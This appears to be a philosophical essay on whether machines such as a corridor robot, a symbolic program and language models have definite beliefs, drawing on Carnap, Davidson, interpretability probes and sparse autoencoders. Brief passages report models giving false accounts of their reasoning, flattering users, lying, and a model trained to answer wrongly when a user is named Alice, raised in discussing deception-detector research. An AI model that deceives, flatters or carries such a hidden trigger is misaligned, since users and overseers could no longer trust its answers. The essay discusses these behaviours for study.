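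Training offers a more promising guide. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model was trained on the task with names, simpler and simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. Almost any network matches an algorithm under some translation, but a match under a simple translation is a substantive fact about a trained network. The Othello results have this kind of support. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked far better on the trained network than a linear probe did on an untrained one, and simply adding a direction changed the moves as predicted. But simplicity comes in degrees, and where two translations are about equally simple, the content may still be indeterminate.

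### Believing, supposing and wanting

Even if researchers overcome these problems and show that a state has the content "the corridor is blocked", they would still have to show that the system *believes* it. Chalmers gives the example of someone who supposes that it is raining, to work out that the match would then be cancelled, without necessarily believing that it is raining or wanting it to. He reviews the main methods for looking inside AI systems and finds that none of them yet identifies the full range of attitudes.

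One method locates facts in a model by damaging and repairing its activations. Researchers garble the words "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt so that the model no longer outputs "Paris" as the tower's location, then restore the original activations at one point after another until it does. They can also change the weights at that point so that the model outputs "Rome". Given a prompt from someone who wants to see the tower, the edited model then outputs advice to fly to Rome, which looks like a change of belief. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

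Probes are also limited because researchers usually have to choose a proposition in advance, know when it is true, and train a probe for it. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced this work by training separate probes for names and countries, and another to match names with countries. Together, these can produce a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every combination. But all of these probes look for something like belief, and it is not obvious how to train one for goals when nobody knows independently what the system's goals are.

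*Sparse auto-encoders* are networks that learn, without being given a list of things to look for, to describe another network's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used up to 34 million features to describe the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with only about a hundred active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

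Most such features seem to correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. As Chalmers points out, if the features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Some features may not correspond to concepts at all. One was active when the model flattered people, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

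Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text often gives a false account of why the model answered as it did, and it probably leaves out many of the attitudes that influenced the answer. It therefore falls short of the log of thoughts that Chalmers wants, although it is written in complete sentences and can include explicit goals and probabilities.

Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use comes closest to separating belief from other attitudes, since it requires the model to use a state in the way appropriate to belief. They admit that this is hard to test without knowing what else the model is doing. Accurate beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive, but it would write very different things in each case. An intervention on one answer might not show which role the state plays.

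The difference between believing, supposing and wanting something would be easier to find in a robot that can plan and act. If the robot believes that the corridor is blocked, it takes another route. If it only supposes so, it works out the other route but continues down the corridor. If it wants the corridor blocked, it might park across the doorway. A probe could find the same proposition in all three cases, so researchers would have to track how the state affects planning and action over time.

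The Othello network's states carry fairly definite information about which squares the current player holds, but nothing the network does distinguishes believing that a disc is on a square from supposing it. It predicts moves in the same way whether the transcript comes from a real game or from one that somebody made up to see how it would go. Chalmers's category of generalized attitudes can cover the network either way, but it leaves open whether the network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

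## Whether machines or people are the more definite case

Researchers can record every number inside the Othello network and still be unsure whether it believes anything. Everyone agrees that a nurse has beliefs, though nobody can identify them by examining her brain. Philosophers have disagreed about which is the clearer case. Rudolf Carnap thought we could determine the meaning of a robot's words more fully than that of a person's, because we can study how the robot works. Donald Davidson imagined an artificial man whose workings we understand completely, and argued that we would still have to interpret him as we interpret anybody else.

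### Carnap's robot

Carnap's *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955) responds to Quine's doubts about meaning. A word's *extension* is the things it applies to, and its *intension* is the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. Quine accepted that a linguist could discover extensions, but he doubted that there was anything further for her to be right or wrong about.

Carnap's example is a German speaker who, like Lewis's subject, is named Karl. Two linguists agree on which animals in the world Karl calls "Pferd", but one translates the word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no actual animal can show who is right. Carnap's solution was to describe a unicorn to Karl, or show him a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". His answer would support one translation over the other.

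On this account, the intension of a word for a speaker is roughly the general condition under which the speaker is willing to apply it. An intension is therefore a disposition, and Carnap described two ways to investigate dispositions. To find out whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate, we can drive it, or we can study its engine and calculate. He called the second method *structure analysis*. Nobody could use it on a human brain, so he considered a robot whose blueprint we have.

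The robot has an eye that looks at objects, a slot for cards that describe a kind of object in the robot's own language, and another slot for a single word. An investigator enters a word and either shows the robot an object or inserts a description, to ask whether the word applies to that object or to anything that fits the description. The robot affirms, denies or abstains. An investigator who has the blueprint can calculate the answers without running the robot. She might find that it would affirm that a word applies to everything with one property and deny that it applies to anything with another. The boundary of the word's intension then lies somewhere between the two, and for a colour word the gap may be small. Once she has interpreted some words this way, she can use them to write descriptions and interpret the rest.

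Calculation also covers cases that nobody could set up. We can work out what the robot would answer if it were shown a unicorn, even though there are none. The method even works for things that the laws of physics rule out, such as liquid iron at 60 °F, because the investigator can suppose that someone feeds in a card describing it. She can't suppose that the robot sees the iron, because she relies on iron being solid at that temperature when she assumes that the robot's cogwheels won't melt.

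Carnap concluded that structure analysis is more powerful than watching behaviour, since it can give a general answer and sometimes a complete one. A robot's words can also be more exact than a person's, because a robot with a fixed threshold has an answer for every case. Carnap thought the intension of "Mensch" (human being) was not quite clear even to Karl, who has probably never considered what he would call a creature halfway between a man and a lion.

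To try Carnap's method on the corridor robot, suppose engineers add a loudspeaker that answers yes or no when we ask whether "obstacle" applies to what is ahead, and that the answer depends only on F. We can calculate from the program that the robot will say yes to a wall, a balloon and a cloud of steam. By Carnap's definition, "obstacle" then applies to all three. This result is definite, but it means the robot can't misapply the word, which is the disjunction problem again. Carnap knew that Karl might call something a "Hund" by mistake, and he counted such errors among the ordinary uncertainties of research. Knowing the blueprint doesn't help with this, because we can use it to predict the robot's answers but not to tell which of them are mistakes.

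### Davidson's artificial man

Davidson's 1973 essay "The Material Mind" (collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) describes a thought experiment in which scientists understand the brain in complete physical detail and someone has built a man, called Art, from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically indistinguishable from a man. He answers questions, and when a pin pricks him he jumps and makes a sound like "Ouch!" His makers can explain all these movements in terms of physics.

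Davidson conceded a good deal to anyone who hopes to learn Art's beliefs from how he was built. If physical and mental events cause one another, he argued, then each mental event is a physical event, so we could match any finite list of Art's mental events with physical descriptions. But he denied that we could find a physical formula for something like believing that Beethoven died in Vienna, which covers an unlimited range of possible cases. He compared this with a result in logic: a rich language may contain a unique description of each of its own true sentences, but if it is consistent, it cannot contain a predicate that applies to all the true sentences and no others. Similarly, we could have a physical description of each of Art's beliefs without a general rule for picking out a belief in physical terms.

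So a complete understanding of the machinery could not by itself compel us to say that Art believes Beethoven died in Vienna. We would first have to observe and interpret his larger movements, as we do with other people. If we opened him up and found a radio receiver through which somebody else was controlling him, though, we would no longer be tempted to credit him with thoughts. Finding the kind of circuits that engineers use to process information would not show that he has thoughts, because, as Davidson pointed out, what would be information for us, if Art were only a tool, need not be information for Art.

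Davidson added that it makes no essential difference that Art is artificial. If we had the same physical knowledge of an ordinary man, we would learn no more about his mind from it than we do about Art's. Davidson's view therefore doesn't make either machines or people the more definite case.

Davidson rejected some easy arguments for his conclusion. One is that a man can greet a woman by bowing, winking or whistling, so no physical description could cover all greetings. Davidson replied that things of any one kind, including the events that physicists describe, differ in endless ways. He based his conclusion instead on the claim, developed in companion essays, that we ascribe attitudes by a standard of rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he denied that strict laws connect mental states with physical states, or even with one another.

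Patrick Suppes, who had once run experiments on decision making with Davidson, doubted that this sets psychology apart. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, agrees that psychology cannot be reduced to physics, but points out that modern physics is itself largely statistical. He also thinks that psychology has serious statistical laws. In one simple model, a child who is learning a concept guesses correctly with probability p until she learns it, and has a fixed chance c of learning it on each trial. The probability of a correct answer on trial n is then

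1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)^(n − 1).

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, this gives 50 per cent on the first trial, about 80 per cent on the fifth and about 93 per cent on the tenth. The model is a good reply to someone who thinks learning obeys no laws. It is less helpful for identifying what a child believes, because the experimenter has to decide beforehand which concept the child is learning and which answers are correct.

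The lack of a general formula would not make Art's beliefs indeterminate. As Suppes notes, Davidson also used *supervenience*, the idea that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The physical facts might then determine each of Art's beliefs even though no law lets us calculate them.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Carnap and Davidson both allow that we could predict everything a machine would do, but they disagree about what else we would need to do to interpret it. For Carnap, once we know the conditions under which the robot affirms a word, we know what the word means. Davidson would say that we have already interpreted the robot when we call one of its outputs an affirmation.

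Carnap's description of the robot takes this step for granted, because he says that the three outputs are *for* affirming, denying and abstaining. If we swap the first two labels, all our calculations about which output follows which input remain correct, but a word that seemed to mean "red" now means "not red". McDermott's warning about names in programs applies to these labels too. We could try to find out which label is right through Davidson's kind of interpretation, by watching what else the robot does, such as whether it fetches a red block when asked for one.

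Carnap still seems right that a machine is easier to investigate than a person, at least if the machine is simple enough for us to calculate what it will do. With the blueprint, we can work out a robot's answers to questions nobody has asked it, whereas Karl would have to answer them one by one. But this doesn't show that the machine's words have more definite meanings, since an investigator who has finished all the calculations may still have to choose between interpretations.

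### Comparing three machines with a person

The answer may also depend on the machine, since the corridor robot, McCarthy's program with stored sentences, and a language model have different strengths.

| Feature | Corridor robot | Program with stored sentences | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internal states | Complete and easy | Complete, if someone stops the program to look | Complete, but hard to interpret | Partial |
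| Designer's specification | Covers the purpose of F | Covers each symbol | Covers behaviour more than internal states | None |
| Needs and interests | One task, set by engineers | Whatever goals programmers enter | Set by training and by users | Many, and the person's own |
| Bodily contact | One sensor and some wheels | None, unless engineers add it | Often images and tools, but usually no body | Several senses and constant action |
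| Stability of answers | Complete | Complete for the same formula | High on familiar facts, lower elsewhere | High on everyday facts, lower elsewhere |
| One clear subject | Yes | Usually | Disputed | Usually |

We can inspect all three machines more fully than we can a person, but this only helps us discover content that is already there. It may not help much, since we know everything about F in the corridor robot and still have four candidates for its content. A language model is harder to interpret, as the failures of truth probes on negated sentences showed.

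The designer's specification gives machines a more promising advantage. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy suggested that the beliefs and goals we ascribe to a program are likely to resemble the structure its designer had in mind. A programmer can therefore often diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough of the code to find how the program represents that belief and what produced it. Nobody wrote a comparable specification of what any part of the human brain was supposed to represent.

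The designer's plan is a reason to think that a program with stored sentences has definite content, but only if one accepts that such a plan can give a state a function, and only in cases the designer thought of. The argument is weakest for language models, because their internal states come from training.

People have more varied needs than simple robots do. A person gets hungry and tired, wants company, and has to use the same beliefs to meet all of these needs. If Bergman is right that a state with many uses has more definite content, this variety helps make the content of people's beliefs more definite. A nurse who believes that the pills are in the second drawer can use that belief to give a patient his dose, order more stock or stop a child from finding them. These uses have little in common except that they depend on where the pills are. Engineers could give a robot just as many uses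 for one state, so people have this advantage over today's simple robots but not over machines in general.

Bodily contact also favours people, and on this point the corridor robot does better than a language model. Davidson himself would not have given the robot much credit for it, because he held that a creature without language can't have beliefs. He thought a believer must have the concept of belief and understand that beliefs can be mistaken. Suppes found this hard to accept. Children learn to crawl well before they can talk, and in his view they form beliefs as they learn about what they can and can't manage. He doubted that even a three-year-old who speaks in short phrases has a general concept of belief. If Suppes is right, a robot that learned from its own collisions would be a better candidate for definite beliefs about corridors than a model that had only read about them.

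The advantage is smaller for beliefs about things people cannot encounter directly. No living person witnessed Beethoven's death in Vienna, and most people know of it from text, as a language model does. But a person brings to that text some experience of cities and of people dying, which we expect to affect how she understands it.

### How definite people's beliefs are

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on what they called *choice blindness*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 per cent of the altered trials, and on no more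 than 26 per cent even when those who said afterwards that something had been wrong are counted. Many people readily explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had.

Suppose a woman chooses the face on the left and a few seconds later explains why she prefers the face on the right. Her choice suggests that she found the left one more attractive, but her explanation suggests the opposite. She may have had a definite opinion and forgotten it, or perhaps she had no opinion settled enough to last those few seconds.

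The experiment is better evidence that people's explanations are unreliable than that their beliefs in general lack definite content. The choices were quick and unimportant, and nothing later in the session depended on them. If someone had swapped the woman's house key for a stranger's, she would have noticed when it didn't open her door.

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stephen Stich described Mrs. T, who was young when President McKinley was shot in 1901 and lost much of her memory late in life. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she would say he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead, and she no longer knew what an assassination was.

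Most of us would hesitate to say that Mrs. T still believed McKinley was assassinated, although she surely once did. Her memory failed gradually, so there was probably no day on which the belief ended. The same doubt arises for a program that contains the formula *Assassinated(McKinley)* but has no rule that would let it conclude that McKinley is dead. We can find the formula in its memory, and the designer can tell us what it was meant to express, but we have no more reason to credit the program with the belief than we had with Mrs. T. Adding rules about death, presidents and guns would give us more reason to do so. So being able to read a program's stored sentences doesn't by itself make its beliefs more definite than a person's.

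Schwitzgebel calls someone an *in-between* believer if they have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others. One of his examples from earlier work is Ben, who learns that the bridge on his way to work is closed. Ben would tell anyone who asked that it is closed, but out of habit he keeps driving towards it. Schwitzgebel thinks we can describe Ben's dispositions in full without insisting on a yes or no answer to whether he believes the bridge is closed.

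It is unclear whether Ben has the belief, but nobody doubts that the belief in question is about the bridge. With F, however, we can grant that the corridor robot has a belief and still not know which of four it is. Mrs. T is a harder case because she seems to have lost part of the content along with the belief. These examples show that human belief is often patchy, but they give much less support to the claim that a healthy person's everyday beliefs are open to rival interpretations. That claim rests on arguments like Quine's and Kripke's.

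### How steady a model's stated beliefs are

The corridor robot responds the same way every time, but that doesn't make the content of its beliefs definite. Consistency matters more for a language model, because its responses are often most of the evidence for its beliefs.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues measured how far models' stated beliefs shift during long interactions. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions of safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 per cent on political issues after it read texts that supported the opposing side. In tasks where the choice of tool reflected a belief, the models' choices changed in line with their stated beliefs. OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date.

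Some of these shifts are reasonable. We would think a person stubborn if she never changed her mind after reading several good articles for the other side. A shift is more worrying when the model has no new reason for it, as when someone merely rewords the question. The shifts in tool choice suggest that more changed than the model's words. But if a model adopts a new position in each conversation, each belief lasts only as long as the conversation.

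A model that contradicts an earlier statement may be lying, but it may also be playing a part, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this as a problem for researchers who want examples of models that lie. They report that prompts sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, in which case the contradictory answer could be honest. They conclude that establishing a current model's beliefs and goals is difficult at best, and that the facts might not determine them at all.

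One suggestion for telling whether a model is trying to deceive is to look at how it behaves in closely related situations. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door open. If it whines just as hopefully when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better. Similarly, if developers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, the wrong answers are probably a response to the name and reveal little about what the model believes or what it wants Alice to believe.

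These tests are harder to interpret for a model than for a dog. Changing a model's situation means changing its prompt, which may alter the belief we hoped to hold fixed. Asking a person about her beliefs can also change them, but we can usually compare her answers with her life outside the conversation. If she tells her doctor that she has stopped smoking, the ashtray at home is some evidence of whether she believes it.

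A satirical blog post from January 2026, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, makes the case for treating people and models alike. When its speaker tries to discuss language models' "beliefs" about medical decisions, the audience objects that models don't have any. He replies that the beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask, and often fail to explain what people decide. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human answers are always consistent, but it compares only what people and models report. The nurse would have beliefs about the drawer even if she answered a questionnaire poorly, because she opens it every day.

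### Which entity would be the believer

The corridor robot is one machine with one program. If several such robots share a map, we might say the fleet believes a corridor is blocked, but we still know which machines and map we mean. With a language model, it is less clear what would hold the belief.

One candidate for the believer is the trained network, which a company can run in thousands of conversations at once. In that case, if the network argues for waffles in one conversation and for eggs in another, it seems to hold both opinions. We could avoid this by adapting McCarthy's rule and crediting the network only with what it maintains in all ordinary conversations. It would then believe that Paris is the capital of France and have no view on breakfast. The network would have rather few beliefs, but they would be fairly stable.

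In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that the systems we talk to are at least *quasi-agents*, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies the agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. A data centre can use different computers for successive replies to the same user, and one computer can serve many users, so if the agent were the hardware, one conversation could involve several agents and one agent could be holding many conversations. Chalmers compares these virtual entities to the office workers in the television series *Severance*, who have separate streams of memory for work and home in the same body.

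The proposal fits the case of a user who tells a model that Lu teaches French history and expects it to remember this ten minutes later, since the information is only in that conversation. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out conscious experience. For anyone who thinks that only experience makes a thought definite, identifying the right conversation would not be enough, though it is still useful to know which entity we are asking about.

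A conversation can also contain more than one point of view. A model asked to write an argument between a doctor and a sceptical patient need not agree with either. This suggests that the believer might be the character the model portrays. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed an account of this kind in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a chatbot as playing a part, even when that part is a helpful assistant.

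They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model may generate a statement that it has thought of an object without having selected one. If we generate the final answer several times from the same point at the end of the game, it may name a different object each time, and each object will fit the earlier answers. So although the character says it has one object in mind, there may be no fact about which object that is.

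This is a clearer case of indeterminacy than any we have found in a healthy person, and the indeterminacy depends on how the system works. If the model can keep private notes and writes "teapot" before the first question, later answers can depend on that note. The character then has a definite object in mind, if we count the notes as part of the character.

Work on how models predict text supports the idea that they keep track of characters. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a passage's likely author, and that these inferences can affect what it writes next. For example, if a story's narrator thinks that a corridor is blocked, the model may have an internal state that leads it to write that the narrator looks for another way round. A probe that picked out this state might be detecting the model's own belief that the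 corridor is blocked, or only information that the narrator believes so, which has a different content and concerns the narrator's belief rather than the model's.

People act too, but an actor who plays a doctor has opinions of her own, and we can ask for them after the performance. If we tell a model to stop acting, we may just get the assistant, which on Shanahan's account is another role. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about models that researchers instruct to play a deceptive character. It is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive anyone or is only following instructions for a piece of fiction.

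If the character is the believer, we can follow it from one conversation to another, or through a system in which several copies of a network produce its words. But characters have gaps. Conan Doyle never said how many hairs Sherlock Holmes had on his head, so no number is correct. A model's character might likewise have no belief about anything that neither the conversation nor the model's general tendencies settle. The nurse has gaps too, but she may believe that the third drawer sticks because she has opened it, even if nobody has ever asked her about it.
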